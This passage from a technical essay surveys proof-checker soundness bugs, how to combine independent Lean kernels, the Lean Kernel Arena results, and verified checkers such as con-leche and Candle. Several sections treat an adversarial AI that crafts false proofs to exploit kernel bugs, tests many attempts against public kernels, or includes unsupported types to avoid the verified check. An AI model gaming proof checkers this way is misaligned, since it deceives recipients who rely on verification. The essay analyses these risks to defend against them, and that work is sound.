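The next task is to re-check the stored proofs. This is easiest if the recipient kept the exported files, because a repaired checker can read them directly as long as the export format has not changed. Otherwise the recipient has to compile the project under the repaired version of Lean, and compilation may fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. A release that contains little except the repair, such as Lean 4.32.2, makes such failures less likely. Rocq's compiled files work only with the version that produced them, so Rocq users must recompile before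 they run coqchk. Isabelle users normally have no stored proofs and must repeat the whole build.

If the bug could have let a proof tamper with the machine that checked it, the recipient should re-check the proof on a clean machine, because the old installation may no longer be reliable.

If the repaired checker rejects a declaration that the old one accepted, the recipient needs to find out what depends on it:

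1. Use the error message to identify the rejected declaration.
2. If it is a theorem, replace its proof with `sorry` and rebuild the project.
3. List the axioms of every important theorem. Those that depend on the rejected theorem now show `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean uses for missing proofs.
4. If the rejected declaration is a type or another definition, remove it instead and see which later declarations no longer compile.

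The affected theorems have no valid proof until someone repairs the rejected part, but they may still be true. If an author used an unusual definition by accident, a small change may fix the proof. If the declaration serves only to trigger the bug, the recipient should re-check everything else from the same AI system, starting with the results that other work depends on most.

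## Adding independent checkers

Running a second kernel on a proof takes little computation. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean kernels, nanoda checks the Mathlib library in about 16 minutes of processor time, half of what the official kernel needs. The added safety is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the second kernel also accepts a false proof that the first one accepted.

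### De Moura's case for many kernels

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura argued for many separately written kernels, claiming that every bug had been caught by some independent kernel. The Lean project argued similarly in its June slides that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. That summer's bugs were a hard test of his claim. The table covers the seven soundness bugs in the official kernel and the overflow in Lean's memory management.

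| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14498, leftover variables | Had the bug | Not exposed, since the fault does not survive export | Not stated |
| #14577, unused parameters | Had the bug | Did not have it, but an older version accepted the Collatz "disproof" through an unrelated bug | Had the bug |
| #14609, module system | Had the bug | Caught it | Not stated |
| #14613, levels that simplify to `Prop` | Had the bug | Caught it | Not stated |
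| #14616, clashing names | Had the bug | Caught it | Not stated |
| #14806, chained equality answers | Had the bug | Rejected both false proofs | Not stated |
| #14807, types that would not reduce | Had the bug | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have it |
| #14838, reference-count overflow | Exposed | Not exposed | Probably exposed, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

De Moura's claim narrowly holds. For every bug in the table, at least one other kernel seems to have been unaffected, though not always the same one. Someone who ran the official kernel and nanoda would have accepted the false proof based on #14807, and someone who ran the official kernel and lean4lean could have accepted one based on #14577. A user had to run all three to be protected against both bugs.

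For a short time in July, the Collatz "disproof" could have passed all three kernels, because Lean4lean had the bug behind it and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the proof for a different reason. Even if at least one kernel catches each bug, the recipient has to know in advance which kernel to run.

Lean4lean's failure is easier to explain than Nanoda's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the program as derived directly from the official C++ kernel, likely to share some of its bugs, and "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda's failure is more troubling because Chris Bailey wrote that checker separately in another language.

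### The chance that two checkers accept the same false proof

Let p_A be the proportion of false proofs that checker A accepts, and p_B the same proportion for checker B. The chance that both accept a randomly chosen false proof is:

```
P(both accept) = p_A × p_B + Cov(A, B)
```

The last term is the covariance, which measures how far the two checkers fail on the same proofs. It is zero if their failures are independent, and positive if a proof that fools A is more likely than other false proofs to fool B. Suppose that each checker accepts 1% of false proofs:

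| How the checkers are related | Chance that B accepts a false proof that A accepted | p_A × p_B | Covariance | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B repeats a tenth of A's failures | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 1 in 1,000 |
| B repeats half of A's failures | 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 1 in 200 |
| B is a copy of A | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 |

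The second checker, B, accepts 1% of false proofs in every row, but adding it cuts the rate of accepted false proofs a hundredfold in the first row and not at all in the last. When the checkers share even a small part of their failures, the covariance accounts for most of the chance that both accept a false proof. A recipient therefore gains more from a second checker that fails on different proofs than from one that fails slightly less often.

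An exported proof could apparently exploit four of the summer's bugs (#14577, #14613, #14806 and #14807), and an up-to-date nanoda shared one of them. If false proofs used the four bugs equally often, adding nanoda would have reduced the risk by a factor of about four, far less than we would expect if the two programs failed independently. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only four bugs, but they are enough to rule out treating the programs as independent.

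### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without cooperating. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted.

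Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. However, at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about a tenth as many joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with very high confidence.

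Different programmers made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they had copied from each other. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model of this effect in 1985. Suppose that 1% of false proofs are tricky enough that half of all kernels accept each one, and that no kernel accepts the other 99%. On average, a kernel accepts 0.5% of false proofs, so if failures were independent, two kernels would both accept one in 40,000. But two kernels chosen at random both accept, on average, a quarter of the tricky proofs, which is one false proof in 400. Their failures therefore have positive covariance even if the kernels share no code.

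The 1986 experiment used students and random inputs, so it is an imperfect guide to experts writing kernels today or to malicious inputs. The reason for the joint failures still applies, though, because nested inductive types and the special treatment of propositions are hard for anyone to implement. Lean kernel developers also have a problem that the students did not. Breitner (2026) remarked in *Lean Kernel Arena* that they have little to rely on as a specification other than the official kernel. A developer who is unsure about a rule is likely to look up what that kernel does, and may copy a mistake without copying any code.

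### Thirty-six entries in the Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner announced the Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February and 36 by late November, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each checker on exported files: 97 invalid proofs that it should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker can also decline a test, for example because it does not support a feature. The site counts crashes and timeouts as declining.

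Fifteen entries reject all 97 invalid proofs, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Another twelve decline at least one but accept none. The remaining nine accept at least one invalid proof:

| Entry | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Of these, accepted by another entry too |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 0 |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 2 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 2 |
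| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | 1 |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 2 |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 4 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 4 |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 5 |

The failures cluster, as Knight and Leveson's experiment would predict. No entry accepts any of 83 of the invalid proofs, but six accept the same one, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. As its name suggests, it concerns the recursors of nested types and the rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal, the two areas that caused most of the official kernel's trouble in the summer.

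The table can be used to estimate the covariance. Excluding the two pairs of entries with related names, there are 23 cases in which two entries accept the same invalid proof. There would be about three if each entry's failures were spread at random over the 97 tests. For example, lazylean accepts three invalid proofs, and nanoclo accepts two of the same three and no others. Even one shared failure between them would be unlikely by chance. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because many of the 97 tests are simple exercises that only an unfinished kernel would fail.

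#### How many of the 36 are really separate

Many entries are variants of one another. Some are the same program compiled differently, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, and there are two versions of the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes that entry as a fork, or modified copy, of nanoda. Grouping the entries by name and description leaves at most 24 separate lines of development. The true number is probably lower, since programs with different names can share code. The entries mathgraph and sokonanoda may be one such pair, since they take almost exactly the same time on nearly every large test.

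The results also suggest that two of the five kernels Lean now includes are related. Con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust, but they decline the same nine tests. Both also accept a corner case about propositions that every other checker rejects or declines, except for two entries with similar names. Independently written programs would be unlikely to match so closely. Since lean4lean derives from the official kernel, the five kernels probably provide about three independent checks. Running all five is still worthwhile because related programs can differ in the part that contains a bug.

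#### What the Arena's results leave open

A perfect score means a kernel handles the mistakes people have already thought of. An earlier round of the Arena had 49 invalid proofs, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that this fork of nanoda rejected all of them. The suite has almost doubled since then, and the old score could not show how a kernel would do on the new tests. The official kernel also now rejects every invalid proof, partly because its developers repaired it after each discovery.

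A kernel's description of itself may be unreliable. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls the program "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the program is one of the six that accept `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. An AI agent wrote it in Vow, a new language designed for such agents. As AI systems write more kernels, similarities in their training may become another reason for kernels to share mistakes.

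The Arena also leaves out most of the checking procedure. Kernels receive a finished export as text, so the tests don't cover the sandbox, the exporter, or the comparison with a trusted statement. Jason Rute suggested extending the site to comparator and similar tools, but Breitner preferred to keep it to kernels for now.

Finally, someone has to determine the right answer to each test. In January the Arena marked nanoda as wrong for accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. James Hanson asked whether this mattered, and Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but the official kernel and lean4lean both rejected such declarations. Bailey added the check within the hour. Matching the other kernels was a sensible way to settle a cosmetic difference, but it could do harm if the official kernel wrongly accepted something that a new kernel rejected. The new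 kernel's author might assume that the new kernel was at fault and change it to match.

Even so, writing the tests has improved the kernels. One test, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, exposed a serious mistake in nanoda. An exported file contains the computation rules for each recursor, and a kernel should generate these rules itself and compare them with the file's. Nanoda in effect compared the file's rules with themselves, so the comparison always succeeded. A file could therefore include a false recursion rule for the natural numbers, which was enough to prove `False`. The official kernel did not have this mistake, so running both kernels would have been safe.

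### A proof built to pass both checkers

The formula above applies to false proofs that arrive at random. An honest author's mistake would fit a bug in the official kernel only by chance, and is even less likely to fit a bug in nanoda as well. A malicious author chooses the proof, so what matters is whether any false proof exists that both checkers accept, however rare such proofs are.

Bugs in two checkers do not automatically let an attacker build a false proof that passes both. Suppose that checker A wrongly accepts one kind of declaration and checker B wrongly accepts another. Each checker still rejects the declaration that the other accepts, so a file containing both declarations fails in both checkers. The attacker needs a single invalid declaration that both checkers wrongly accept, possibly for different reasons.

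The Collatz bug made it unusually easy to fool a second checker as well, because the unchecked argument could be any expression, including one chosen to exploit a fault in that checker. Lean's release notes warned that this was possible "by the nature of this bug". For someone who uses several kernels, a bug that skips a check entirely is more dangerous than one that gets a particular calculation wrong, because it gives an attacker more freedom.

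Because Lean's kernels are public, an attacking AI can also test many attempts on its own machine and submit only one that passes. If each attempt independently had a one in 10,000 chance of fooling both kernels, 10,000 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an AI that has read the kernels' source code would do better than random guessing. The calculation still shows why a failure rate measured on ordinary proofs is a poor guide to the risk from malicious ones.

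An additional checker helps here because the attacker must fool it with the same file that fools the others. It helps most if the attacker did not expect it. A company that trains an AI on proofs could keep one kernel out of training and use it only for final checks, so that training never rewards the model for exploiting that kernel. Similarly, a recipient could choose an extra kernel from the Arena after the proof arrives. The extra kernel helps only if it is not a variant of one that the attacker has already fooled.

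### Choosing the next checker

Someone who already runs the official kernel can add a program that differs from it in several ways:

| Choice | Lean example | What it still has in common with the original | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | nanobruijn and sonanoda, from nanoda | Everything the author did not change | Repeats most of the original's bugs |
| Port | lean4lean, from the official kernel | The algorithms | Repeats mistakes in the logic |
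| New program in another language | nanoda, kiota | The rules, and any misunderstanding of them | Can fail on the same difficult cases |
| Different method | lean-inductive-models | Whatever it leaves to an existing kernel | Covers only some kinds of bug |
| Another proof assistant | Importing Lean proofs into Rocq | Very little | The translation can fail or change the statement |

A fork mostly serves to test an idea. Nanobruijn tracks variables differently from nanoda, so it might expose a mistake in nanoda's method, but a check that is missing from nanoda's treatment of inductive types is probably missing from nanobruijn too. To save time, sonanoda skipped some comparisons between the types of proofs when comparing two expressions, assuming the types had to match. Such experiments can add bugs that the original did not have, so neither fork is a good second opinion on a proof that nanoda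 has accepted.

For most Lean users, the best first addition is a new checker written in another language. It avoids errors in Lean's runtime, and its author has to think through each rule again. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is feasible for a determined amateur, who can leave out the checks on inductive types and concentrate on the rest of the kernel. A checker without them is a poor choice against malicious proofs, because they are the part in which Lean's developers have fixed the most bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a new checker that instead recalculates certain facts about recursors that the exported file supplies. This should prevent bugs like the one in nanoda, which compared the file's rules with themselves.

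Lean-inductive-models, which Breitner developed in the summer of 2026, takes a different approach to the most error-prone part of the kernel. Judging by its name, it uses a technique that Lean users had discussed earlier, which is to construct each inductive type from simpler ones and check that the recursor and its computation rules hold for the construction. This resembles how HOL systems build types outside the kernel. A recursor whose type disagrees with its rule should fail this test even if nobody anticipated that disagreement. According to the Lean Language Reference, the tool caught both false proofs based on chained equality answers.

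On the Arena, where its entry is called ind-models, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones. Its running time on most of the longest tests is within a few percent of the official kernel's, which suggests that it uses that kernel for the rest of the work. If so, it would not have caught the bug about types that failed to reduce, because that bug was outside the treatment of inductive types. It is therefore a good complement to nanoda but not a substitute.

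Translating the proof into another proof assistant changes the most at once. Gaëtan Gilbert, a Rocq developer, wrote a plug-in that loads exported Lean proofs into Rocq, where a separately developed kernel checks them. An invalid proof that the official Lean kernel wrongly accepts would also have to get through the translation and satisfy Rocq's own rules. But Lean and Rocq have slightly different logics, so the translator must encode some of Lean's rules in terms of Rocq's, and a valid proof may fail or take too long to check. The recipient also has to confirm that the translated statement means the same as the original.

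Translation should be easier among HOL systems because their logics are very similar. Makarius proposed exporting Isabelle/HOL proofs to OpenTheory, a shared format for HOL proofs, but expected that Isabelle would need changes first. He also wanted a HOL checker that was independently written and maintained, in a different language from the one Isabelle uses. He thought the providers of HOL systems would first have to agree on exactly what the logic is.

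More checkers also produce more false alarms. Lean4lean rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file called `navier-stokes-euler` that both the official kernel and nanoda accept. Discarding every proof that any checker rejects would therefore lose good results. Going by majority vote could overrule the only kernel that is right, as it would have after #14807, when the official kernel and nanoda would have outvoted lean4lean. The recipient should instead respond to a rejection by finding the exact declaration and the rule that the kernels apply differently. A declined test or a timeout needs less investigation, but it does not count as an acceptance.

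## Using a checker that has been proved correct

Even if a recipient runs several kernels, they might all contain the same mistake. Another approach is to prove that one checker never accepts a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) regards this as the real fix for the kernel bugs of summer 2026. Breitner's verified kernel, con-leche, has come with Lean since October. In November the Lean community used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

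### What there is to prove, and Gödel's limit

A developer can prove that a checker follows the rules of its logic, so that everything it accepts has a valid derivation. This is ordinary program verification, as with the CompCert compiler. Ruling out a proof of `False` also requires a proof that the logic itself is consistent, because a checker can correctly follow inconsistent rules.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits that further proof, because a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone proved in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that a certain checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts `False`. This would prove Lean's consistency within Lean, which is possible only if Lean is inconsistent. The proof would then be worthless, because an inconsistent logic proves everything.

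Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, without the axiom of infinity, is consistent. To cover the full logic, he had to add an axiom that provides a much larger collection of sets. Every proof of this kind needs an assumption from outside the logic being proved consistent, so developers can at best choose one that people already believe.

For Lean, logicians know exactly how strong the assumption must be. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added. But consistency is a weak guarantee, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about arithmetic. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent", which can be expressed as a statement about arithmetic.

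*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer connection. Lean's logic and ZFC with the extra cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concern natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form of this kind, so anyone who trusts this set theory has equally good reason to trust Lean's rules on the hypothesis. The result covers only the rules, and a kernel can still implement them incorrectly.

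### MetaRocq

The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, formalizes Rocq's logic in Rocq and verifies a checker against it. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the logic is stable but the kernel's code relies on unwritten assumptions, which later changes can easily break. The paper proves that the project's checker accepts a definition exactly when the formal typing rules allow it. The project's earlier paper, *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020), proved only that the checker accepts nothing the rules forbid.

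The proof assumes that Rocq's logic is strongly normalising, which means that every well-typed expression finishes computing, whatever order the steps come in. This assumption implies consistency:

1. Suppose there were a proof of `False` that used no axioms.
2. By normalisation, it would compute to a final form, and that form would have to start with a constructor of `False`.
3. `False` has no constructors, so there is no such proof.

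Rocq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its own full logic. The checker also needs to assume normalisation in order to work, because it tests whether two expressions are equal by simplifying them as far as possible.

The verified checker leaves out Rocq's module system and two smaller features: template polymorphism, which lets a type such as lists work at several universe levels, and eta-conversion, the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x to f x. It also has no counterpart to the two fast evaluators, and the proof takes the guard checker as given.

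These omissions matter because most of the entries in Rocq's bug list concern modules, the fast evaluators or the guard checker. The guard checker is the most problematic omission, because if it accepts an endless recursion, the normalisation assumption is false. Stérin's search found faults of this kind in Rocq's guard checker, and MetaRocq's theorem would not have prevented them.

The project has still improved Rocq. Sozeau and colleagues found that the official checker was incomplete, meaning it rejected some definitions that the rules allow, and the developers fixed this in version 8.14. That mistake could not lead to a false theorem, but its discovery shows that the proof is detailed enough to expose small differences between the code and the rules.

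To run the checker outside Rocq, the team also verified erasure, the step that strips types and proofs from a Rocq program before translation into a conventional language. A user must still trust that language's compiler and runtime.

### Lean4Lean

Lean4Lean is a checker that handles all of Mathlib, together with an unfinished proof that the checker is correct. In the published version, Carneiro defines Lean's typing rules, proves their basic properties and verifies some representative functions of the checker. This work exposed one soundness bug in the kernel, which has since been fixed. The largest gap in the proof is inductive types, which the checker accepts but the theory does not yet cover.

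Another difficulty was unique typing, the property that if an expression has both type A and type B, then A and B are equal by Lean's rules. A kernel relies on this constantly. For example, when it finds that x equals y and that y equals z, it concludes that x equals z without checking whether both equalities hold at the same type.

Carneiro's earlier published proof of unique typing contained an error. Typing and equality depend on each other, so the proof gave each derivation a rank and worked upwards through the ranks. It relied on the claim that putting a derivation of rank j inside one of rank i gives a result whose rank is the larger of the two, but the rank is actually their sum. Carneiro therefore downgraded unique typing to a conjecture. The error did not put the consistency of Lean's logic in doubt, because consistency can be proved without unique typing, but the proof that the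 checker is correct needs some form of the property. In early 2026 the project's file list on Reservoir still described the relevant file as conjectures.

In October de Moura expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months. Breitner mentions rumours in early December that an AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it. For now, lean4lean is best treated as a careful port of the official kernel with a partial proof. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely, a complete proof would also be evidence that the official kernel's algorithms are correct.

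### Con-leche and con-ron

When the bugs of July 2026 appeared, Breitner looked for something quicker than finishing lean4lean. His first idea was a verifying checker, which justifies each step of each run in a simpler logic. A verified checker instead relies on one proof that covers everything it will ever accept. On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to build a verifying checker by modifying nanoda. Each time the program simplified an expression, it also had to produce a proof in set theory that the old and new expressions meant the same thing.

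After a few weeks the program could check a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. The set-theoretic proofs required a lot of bookkeeping, and the program had to repeat work that an ordinary kernel can skip. When an ordinary kernel applies a function to an argument, the typing rules guarantee that the argument is a legitimate input. The fact that the whole expression denotes an element of some set does not guarantee this, so the program had to work out the types again. Breitner calls such extra work the "certification tax".

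He abandoned the program but kept one piece of it, the tool lean-inductive-models, which can rebuild any Lean inductive type from five basic ones.

Claude then wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, the theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Such a model gives a set-theoretic meaning to each expression:

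- A type stands for a set, and a term of that type stands for an element of the set.
- Two expressions that the kernel treats as equal stand for the same thing.
- `False` stands for the empty set.

Con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`, because such a proof would have to be an element of the empty set. The theorem would be false if con-leche allowed arbitrary axioms, because a file could then assume `False`. Con-leche therefore presumably rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, which relies on an additional axiom.

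Sozeau and colleagues instead proved that their checker matches Rocq's written rules exactly, and they assume that those rules are sound. Con-leche's theorem does not require the checker to match any written rules or the official kernel. Con-leche can accept a declaration that the official kernel rejects, as it does for at least one corner case in the Arena, and the model still guarantees that no contradiction follows. This makes the theorem more useful to someone worried about false proofs. It also addresses doubts about Lean's treatment of nested types, which a proof relative to the rules would leave open.

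#### What con-leche's proof depends on

As Gödel's second incompleteness theorem leads one to expect, the theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Two other dependencies are more practical.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let through an invalid proof. An AI wrote the proof, and by Lean's standard an unreviewed AI proof counts as potentially malicious. Two other kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, accept a 669-megabyte test in the Lean Kernel Arena called `con-leche`, which is presumably an export of the project itself. Con-leche accepts it too, but this is weak evidence, since a checker that accepted everything would do the same.

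The other dependency is Lean's compiler and runtime, since con-leche is written in Lean. An overflow like the one in Lean's reference counts could make con-leche accept a false proof even though its source code is correct. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron carries out the same checking algorithm.

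De Moura argues that the same fault is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's compilers and runtimes, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected. That seems right for the runtimes, but the two compilers may share LLVM. Both kernels also rely on the same theorem, so any gap in it would affect con-ron too. A user of con-ron also has to trust Aeneas's translation of Rust into Lean.

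#### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a demanding test of con-leche, with 175,187 modules and an exported file of about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80 threads. Con-leche also has a mode, written separately from comparator, that compares the proof with a trusted statement. This mode confirmed all five main theorems.

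The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 had declined the same file because it contains a reflexive type, which they did not support. A reflexive type has a constructor that takes a function returning elements of the type itself. Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. The successful run used the `--verified` setting, which suggests that con-leche also has settings its proof does not cover, so a recipient should record which setting was used.

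### Candle, Milawa and a checker for Isabelle

Con-leche's proof stops at source code. The proof for Candle, the HOL Light clone, goes all the way to the machine code that the processor runs. Candle's developers carried it out in HOL4, a related proof assistant. Their proof joins several results together:

1. HOL's rules and definitions are sound when types stand for sets.
2. Candle's kernel creates theorems only by following those rules.
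3. Nothing a user types can forge a theorem or tamper with the kernel's data.
4. The compiler preserves all of this when it produces machine code.

The third result closes the loophole that OCaml's overwritable strings created in HOL Light. The fourth comes from CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. The final theorem is that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. It assumes that a suitable set theory with an infinite set exists, which HOL4 cannot prove, and that the developers' model of the processor and operating system is accurate.

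Milawa was verified down to machine code before Candle was. Jared Davis designed it as a small prover for a simple logic of recursive functions. Its kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp. A user can replace the proof checker with a more powerful one after using the current checker to prove that the new one accepts only provable statements. Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved in HOL4 that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on their verified Lisp runtime, which is 7,500 lines of machine code. They did not need an assumption like Candle's, because HOL4's logic is much stronger than Milawa's and can prove it sound. Their proof does, in effect, assume that HOL4's logic is itself sound.

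Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf verified a checker for Isabelle's proof terms. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement follows from the theory's axioms by the rules of Isabelle's underlying logic. They did not try to prove those axioms consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not affect their result. But Isabelle records definitions as axioms, so the checker would accept a proof that uses a circular definition like the one Kunčar and Popescu found. Kunčar and Popescu's consistency proof for definitions addresses that problem. A user who runs the checker also relies on Isabelle's code generator and on Poly/ML.

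The table compares these checkers. The Lean speeds are processor times for Mathlib on the Arena, relative to the official kernel.

| Checker | Logic covered | Unproved steps down to machine code | Speed | Large libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRocq | Rocq without modules, template polymorphism or eta-conversion | The conventional language's compiler and runtime | Probably slower than Rocq's kernel | No large run seems to be published |
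| lean4lean | All of Lean in practice, but the proof is unfinished | Lean's compiler and runtime | 20% slower | Mathlib |
| con-leche | Nearly all of Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime | About twice as fast | Mathlib and the Riemann hypothesis |
| con-ron | The same as con-leche | Aeneas's translation, Rust's compiler and runtime | About 3.5 times as fast | Mathlib |
| Candle | HOL Light's logic | None | Fast enough for interactive use | Much of HOL Light's standard library |
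| Nipkow and Roßkopf | Isabelle's underlying logic | Isabelle's code generator, Poly/ML | Slow, as its developers acknowledge | A range of selected theories |
| Milawa | Recursive functions with induction | None | Fast enough for long runs | Its own four-gigabyte proof |

### Pairing an ordinary checker with a possibly perfect one

A verified checker also makes it easier to calculate the benefit of running two checkers. With two ordinary checkers, the chance that both accept a false proof depends on how much their failures overlap, which nobody can measure well. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that this calculation is simpler if one of the two might be perfect.

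Let p be the chance that an ordinary checker A accepts a randomly chosen false proof. Let q be the chance that the other checker, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one false proof it would accept. Then:

```
P(both accept) = P(both accept | B imperfect) × q + 0 × (1 − q)
               ≤ P(A accepts | B imperfect) × q
               = p × q
```

The zero is there because a perfect checker accepts no false proofs. The second line uses the most pessimistic assumption about an imperfect B, that it accepts every false proof that A accepts. In the last line, p is already known, so learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A accepts a false proof picked at random.

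If A accepts 1% of false proofs and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both accept a random false proof is at most 1 in 2,000. By comparison, two ordinary checkers that each accept 1% of false proofs would both accept 1 in 200 if they shared half of their failures. The new bound requires an estimate of q, the chance that B is imperfect, instead of an estimate of the overlap. That estimate has to cover every way B could fail, such as a gap in the theorem, a false assumption, or a fault in the compiler, runtime or processor.

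In practice nobody knows p or q exactly, and this brings some dependence back. Imagine that a user considers two situations equally likely:

| Situation | p | q | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's runtime is in good condition | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Lean's runtime has serious faults | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Average | 5.05% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

The correct answer is the average of the products, about 1%, which is twice the result of multiplying the two averages. The results differ because both checkers depend on the same runtime, so evidence against one is also evidence against the other. Con-leche and nanoda would be a better pair than con-leche and the official kernel, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime.

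A deliberately constructed proof casts doubt on another assumption, that the false proof arrives at random. An attacker who has found a bug in A will submit a proof that exploits it, so p becomes 100%, however rarely A fails on other false proofs. The bound is then q, or one in 20 in the first example. This bound is still valid because q already counts any false proof that B would accept. But almost all of the protection now comes from B, so against a malicious AI, making B more likely to be perfect helps more than lowering A's failure rate.

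Checker A still adds some protection here, since the attacker needs one file that both programs wrongly accept. How much it adds depends on whether flaws in the two tend to occur together, a question the bound was supposed to avoid.

### The price in speed and features

Lean now has a fast verified checker, though people used to assume that such a checker would be slow. In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche takes 17 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, while the official kernel takes almost 34. Con-leche can also use several threads, and de Moura reports that it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight.

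Missing features are a bigger drawback. The version of con-leche in the Arena declines six of the 150 valid proofs. Two of these are tiny files with unusual numbering, but another is `cedar`, an 863-megabyte export that the official kernel and nanoda both accept. Declining is the safe way to fail, because a careful recipient treats it as no result. But the recipient may then have no verified result for an unusual proof, and an AI could cause this on purpose by including a type that con-leche does not support. Requiring acceptance by con-leche would stop an AI from avoiding the verified check this way, but the recipient would also send back some good proofs.

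A verified checker is also harder to change. While Adjedj reworks the official kernel, Breitner has to make the same changes in con-leche and repair its proof each time. AI has made this kind of work much faster. Breitner released con-leche less than three months after his first experiment, whereas lean4lean has taken years. The repairs still have to keep up with Lean's releases, and users with an outdated version can run into problems, as happened with the copies that declined the Riemann hypothesis.

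Rocq and Isabelle users have fewer options. MetaRocq's checker omits the parts of Rocq with the worst record of soundness bugs, and Nipkow and Roßkopf's is too slow for routine use on large developments. Candle has neither problem, but its users must work in HOL Light's logic with HOL Light's libraries. Someone who can choose which system an AI must use for its proof therefore has a reason to ask for Lean or Candle, if the necessary definitions exist there.

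## Estimating the risk that remains

Soundness bugs in proof assistants seem to have done almost no practical harm. Schmalz (2012) asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any theorem prover offered stronger guarantees, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties do so. In 2016 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post from January 2026, names no case in which an obscure proof of `False` helped an AI mislead someone, although it predicts such cases as developers reward AI systems for getting proofs accepted.

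There are a few partial exceptions, such as the "solved" open problem that Harrison recalled and Kumar's Collatz "disproof". The three invalid proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also counted as successes on two benchmarks. None of these seems to have damaged later work.

### How a harmful bug would come to light

A theorem that depends on a soundness bug could go unnoticed for a long time. There are three main ways to discover it:

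- **Someone refutes the theorem.** This can happen only if the theorem is false, and most theorems that people formalise already have a proof on paper. An invalid formal proof of a true theorem never leads to a contradiction.
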